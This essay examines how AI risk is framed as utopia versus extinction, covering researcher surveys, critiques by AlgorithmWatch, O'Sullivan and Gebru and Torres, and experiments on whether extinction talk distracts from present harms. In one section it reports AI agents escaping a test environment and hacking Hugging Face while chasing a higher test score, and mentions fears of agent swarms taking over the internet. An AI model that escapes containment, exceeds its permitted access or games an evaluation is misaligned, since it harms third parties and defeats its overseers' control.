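AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take its latest survey, and about 10% replied. It drew its sample from people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less. The answers were also almost two years old by October 2026, a long time in a fast-moving field.

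A common worry about AI Impacts' surveys is that people who fear AI are more likely to respond. The organization's *FAQ* replies that the invitation doesn't mention risk. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as other respondents.

That doesn't answer the complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* about how the question frames the risk. Wording can make a large difference. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't give them an even chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2098. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost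 a million after they saw the odds of other unlikely events.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. AI expertise helps even less with predicting the futures between utopia and extinction, because their likelihood also depends on whether a dictator can hold on to power, how voters react to losing their jobs, and whether digital minds can suffer.

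## What the two-outcome framing does to public debate

Most of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave some probability to middling futures, but public arguments about AI often mention only the best and worst cases. Critics think this is harmful even when the speakers expect neither extreme, because it affects which problems people notice and whom they trust to solve them.

### Who predicts utopia or extinction

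Yudkowsky and Soares present the pessimistic half of the view as a forecast. Company leaders' positions are harder to classify. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity is entering a "rite of passage" that will "test who we are as a species", which seems to imply only two outcomes. But he also called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and said that nothing in the essay is intended to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

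In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It opens by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed", and doesn't say there that the only alternative is extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, hopes both that people will "manage to not die" and that they will secure a positive future. He treats these as separate achievements, much as MacAskill separates Surviving from Flourishing.

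Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, sees a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. That estimate is alarming, but it doesn't commit him to expecting utopia if people survive.

Critics sometimes attribute the two-outcome view to people who reject it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, uses MacAskill and Moorhouse as examples of writers who treat superintelligence as humanity's destiny. It quotes their remark that it is "tempting" to align superintelligent AI and then let it solve our other problems, but also notes their warning that some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help. MacAskill has since argued at length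 that likely futures do not fall into two clusters. The AlgorithmWatch paper also defines longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate our decisions, which is the definition of strong longtermism.

### Whose lives the calls to slow down appeal to

The main reasons people gave in 2026 for slowing AI development concern those alive today. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

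Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a similar reason, saying that companies may have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* reports that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

These arguments, like Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, don't depend on giving any weight to future generations, so people who aren't longtermists can accept them.

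The effect on people alive now can justify even a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, so superintelligence could have prevented at most about 124 million deaths during a two-year delay. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save that many lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points. Longtermism matters more for longer delays, because someone who counts future generations could accept decades of waiting for a much smaller fall in risk.

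Campaigners may still have longtermist motives that they don't state publicly. Their public statements show which reasons campaigners expect others to accept, and those reasons can be sound whatever the campaigners' motives.

### Who gains from the warnings

Loi and colleagues call it an illusion that a policy aimed at preventing human extinction is politically neutral, even though almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. They think the focus on extinction lets officials avoid harder questions about rights, justice and who is made worse off by AI. They accept that future people matter, but object to calculations in which enormous numbers of future lives outweigh present people's rights.

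Critics also say that longtermists conveniently focus on risks that don't threaten AI companies' profits. If superintelligence never arrives or stays under control, the companies can keep making money, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Safety research also makes the companies look responsible.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, and that this role conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated power. His main example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to fire Altman over concerns about his candour, but employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to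 remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that companies put safety aside when it conflicts with the interests of their investors.

The events of 2026 don't fit this account perfectly. OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks, which sets a company back in a close race. But Amodei says that coordinated pacing would avoid sacrificing companies' "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so outsiders have good reason to ask who would benefit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw his proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Others called it a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

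A company can profit from a true warning, so we can't tell from any of this whether the danger is real. But it is a reason to want checks by someone other than the company. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can examine how a company trains its models and report incidents. This answers part of the complaint about accountability, but it wouldn't give citizens a say in whether the company should build the system.

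### Inevitability and large gambles

Loi and colleagues charge people on both sides with *technological determinism*, the belief that technology follows a fixed path whatever societies decide. They say these people first assume that superintelligence might arrive, then treat its arrival as a fact that every policy has to accommodate. They think governments should instead treat superintelligence as one possible result of policy, which governments can promote or avoid.

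O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-twentieth century. He thinks a date that is always a couple of decades away helps companies raise money now and postpone questions about accountability. These failed forecasts are a reason for caution about new ones, but they don't show that the current evidence is equally weak.

The charge of determinism fits some statements better than others. Amodei called humanity's rite of passage "inevitable" in January 2026, but by September he wrote that AI companies should pursue self-improving AI "very carefully, if at all". Loi and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky's 2023 demand to "shut it all down" as a pessimistic form of determinism. This is a strange example, because someone who thought AI was unstoppable would have little reason to demand a shutdown. Yudkowsky predicts what will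 happen if people build superintelligence, and he thinks they can choose not to.

Another complaint is that the framing makes large gambles look reasonable. If the prize is an end to disease and poverty, almost any investment can seem worthwhile. O'Sullivan argues that the public then carries much of the financial risk. If the promised breakthroughs arrive, private companies keep the profits, but if they don't, governments are left with the cost of data centres and industrial policies built around them.

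People can also use the two outcomes to justify risking lives, as readers of Bostrom's timing model might if they overlook its assumptions. But Yudkowsky and Soares use the prospect of extinction to argue for a ban. Whether the framing favours a gamble depends on how likely each outcome is and what would happen without superintelligence. The critics are right that leaving out the outcomes in between can distort the choice. A government that considers only cures and extinction might approve a project that would probably leave a few companies in control of the economy.

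### The TESCREAL critique

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the framing to a family of movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four variously look forward to using technology to transform human beings, create superintelligence or settle space. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky and tries to improve human reasoning.

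Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in members and ideas, and that their ambition to improve or replace humanity has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They think the people who promise utopia through AI and those who fear extinction often share this tradition. They also argue that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups. Separately, Torres fears that people could use longtermism to excuse atrocities.

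The history may help explain why some people who fear superintelligence also want to build it. But a movement with a bad past can still be right about a danger. The label also covers a range of views, from building superintelligence as soon as possible to banning it.

Their practical recommendation doesn't depend on the history. They want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks and test them for safety, instead of trying to build one system that can do everything. A hospital can test an X-ray-reading program against known diagnoses, but nobody can list every task a general system might perform. Someone who fears extinction could support this recommendation too.

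### Whether talk of extinction distracts readers

O'Sullivan thinks debates about extinction push present suffering into the background. He mentions warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by software, and content moderators traumatized by viewing violence and abuse. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* responds to the editorial, and its title suggests that even a fairly low probability can justify discussing a possible disaster if the disaster is big enough.

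In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about other harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats from AI. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

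The existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how they changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
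| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. That experiment had more participants but wasn't an exact repeat, because it asked each person to rate every statement, while the second had asked for only one rating of each kind of risk.

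Overall, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. The evidence therefore counts against a large distraction effect but doesn't rule out a small one. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title makes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the result when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

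*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of respondents afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. This suggests that an event can persuade an interested audience, but we can't infer from a rise in one concern what happened to others.

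Another study suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to win the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want stronger public pressure on AI policy, so the result isn't just convenient for critics of AI safety.

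### What happens to money and laws

Even if readers can worry about two risks at once, money a foundation spends on one is unavailable for the other. The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, so they can't show how years of warnings affect budgets, laws or government attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the study by Hoes and Gilardi, and also leaves open how such warnings affect which experts governments listen to.

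As evidence about institutions, Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme also placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people concerned about existential risk had money and access, but not what the money would otherwise have paid for. The foundation might have spent it on bednets, in which case research on biased algorithms lost no funding.

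O'Sullivan finds a similar bias in legislation. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but put its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain created a taskforce that concentrated on extreme risks, and the European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and risks from future models. These examples show what governments chose to regulate, but to show that warnings about extreme risks distracted them from present harms, we would need to know what they would have done without the warnings. We could compare similar countries where the warnings received more or less attention, or check whether officials moved staff and money away from existing problems.

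Both journalists and experts seem to pay attention to risks other than extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news coverage focuses more than research does on tangible effects on society, such as misinformation and economic harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

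The choice between present and future harms can also leave people out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the contrast between utopia and dystopia nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes the risks for the global South. It mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate chatbots. A government could shift all its attention from extinction to present harms and still consider only those that affect rich countries.

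Some policies would help with both kinds of harm. If companies had to report serious incidents, for example, regulators could learn about agents that attack other computers and about chatbots that encourage self-harm. Campaigners also see an advantage in connecting the two. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups in July and August 2026, found that a successful case for safety rules began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face attack, and only then turned to future catastrophes. But using present harms to introduce a message about catastrophe is different from working to reduce those harms.

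Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could in theory support each other, but they think this stops being true when longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important. The objection is fair against a strong longtermist who controls a fixed budget, because on her view the far future will nearly always come first. It is weaker against someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today. She can compare the lives that a safety programme might save with the people whom better labour laws or fairer algorithms would help, and because she is not counting a vast future population, the answer is not settled in advance.
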